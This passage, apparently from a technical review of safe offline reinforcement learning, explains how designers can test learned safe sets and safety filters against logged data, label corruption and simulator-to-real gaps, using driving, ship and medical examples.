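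The log provides better evidence of excessive caution than of excessive optimism. If a driver starts in a rejected state and stops safely, the state was recoverable, at least if chance played no part. Many such cases mean the set of accepted states is too small. But a violation after an accepted state does not prove that the state should have been rejected. A driver at 50 m and 20 m/s could have stopped in time but may have braked too late.

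To find states that the set wrongly accepts, a designer must know the safest manoeuvre. In a small navigation example, Zheng and colleagues computed the true safe region by simulating maximum braking and turning away from the hazards. A designer can do the same for the car with measured braking limits. Any accepted state from which the car would cross the 2 m line even under full braking is an error.

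For a recursive method, the designer should also check whether the set was still shrinking when training stopped, because stopping too early leaves unsafe states in it. In Wang and Zhang's test against a known kernel, the learned set contained far fewer unsafe states as the number of layers grew, and it left out few safe states at any depth. Its overlap with the kernel passed 99% at layer 8 and levelled off at about layer 10.

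### Counting filtered actions outside the data

A safety filter can replace an action that is common in the log with one that rarely appears there. To measure how often this happens, the designer can compute the distance from each state-action pair to the nearest logged pair and set a threshold that 5% of held-out logged pairs exceed. The designer then runs the filtered controller in the learned dynamics model and measures the fraction of its pairs that exceed the threshold. If 40% do, the barrier and the model are often extrapolating, so a low predicted cost is weak evidence of safety.

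Logged states alone are not enough for this test, because the filter changes which states the system reaches. However, the model may predict those new states incorrectly. The designer should separately count the steps where the filter changed the action, because safety at those steps depends on the correction.

The filter may be right even when the share is high, because full braking can be the right response and still be rare in the log. A separate brake test can show whether the model correctly predicts the effect of full braking.

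### Removing or corrupting the safety information

Deleting some of the violations and retraining shows how much a method depends on them. Xue and colleagues measured the effect by running the retrained policies, but a designer who has only a log can measure how the learned set changes on held-out episodes.

If deleting half of the violations makes the set much larger, the boundary depends on few examples and may miss dangers that appear less often in the log. The designer can also remove every violation of one kind, such as collisions at junctions, and check whether the retrained set still excludes the states that led to them. If it includes those states, it will probably also include states that lead to hazards the log never recorded. If the set hardly changes even after the designer removes every violation, something other than the labels determines it, perhaps the density of the data.

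The mix of episodes in the safe data also affects a policy's costs. Liu and colleagues deleted the high-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the logs, so the most rewarding episodes left were also costly. Policies trained on the Bullet versions of these logs usually had higher costs. Deleting the high-reward episodes from the high-cost half tended to lower costs.

They also simulated wrong labels by giving 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes a low cost and a high reward. Several methods performed worse, and CPQ lost much of its reward on Safety-Gymnasium while its cost rose. A designer whose labels come from human reviewers can run the same test at the reviewers' estimated error rate. If the learned set or the estimated cost changes sharply, the labels need a second review before anyone relies on the policy.

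### From simulators to real records

All the scores compared above come from simulators, and Liu and colleagues warn about overfitting to the three simulators in DSRL. Zheng and colleagues name industrial control and autonomous driving as applications that need hard constraints, but they tested FISOR only in simulation.

Two studies described earlier started from records of real operations. Brahmanage and Kumar computed the cost labels for their ship controller from the distances between ships, and measured close encounters and arrivals in replayed traffic. Sharma and colleagues had no separate safety label for their treatment policy, so harm counted only through the reward. They estimated the policy's return from patient records. Neither study used its policy to steer a real ship or treat patients.

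A designer can get closer to real use by running the controller in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements and proposes actions while the existing operator stays in charge. This shows whether current conditions still resemble the log and how often the controller disagrees with the operator. But the operator's actions still determine which states the system visits, so shadow mode cannot show what would happen in states only the new controller would reach.
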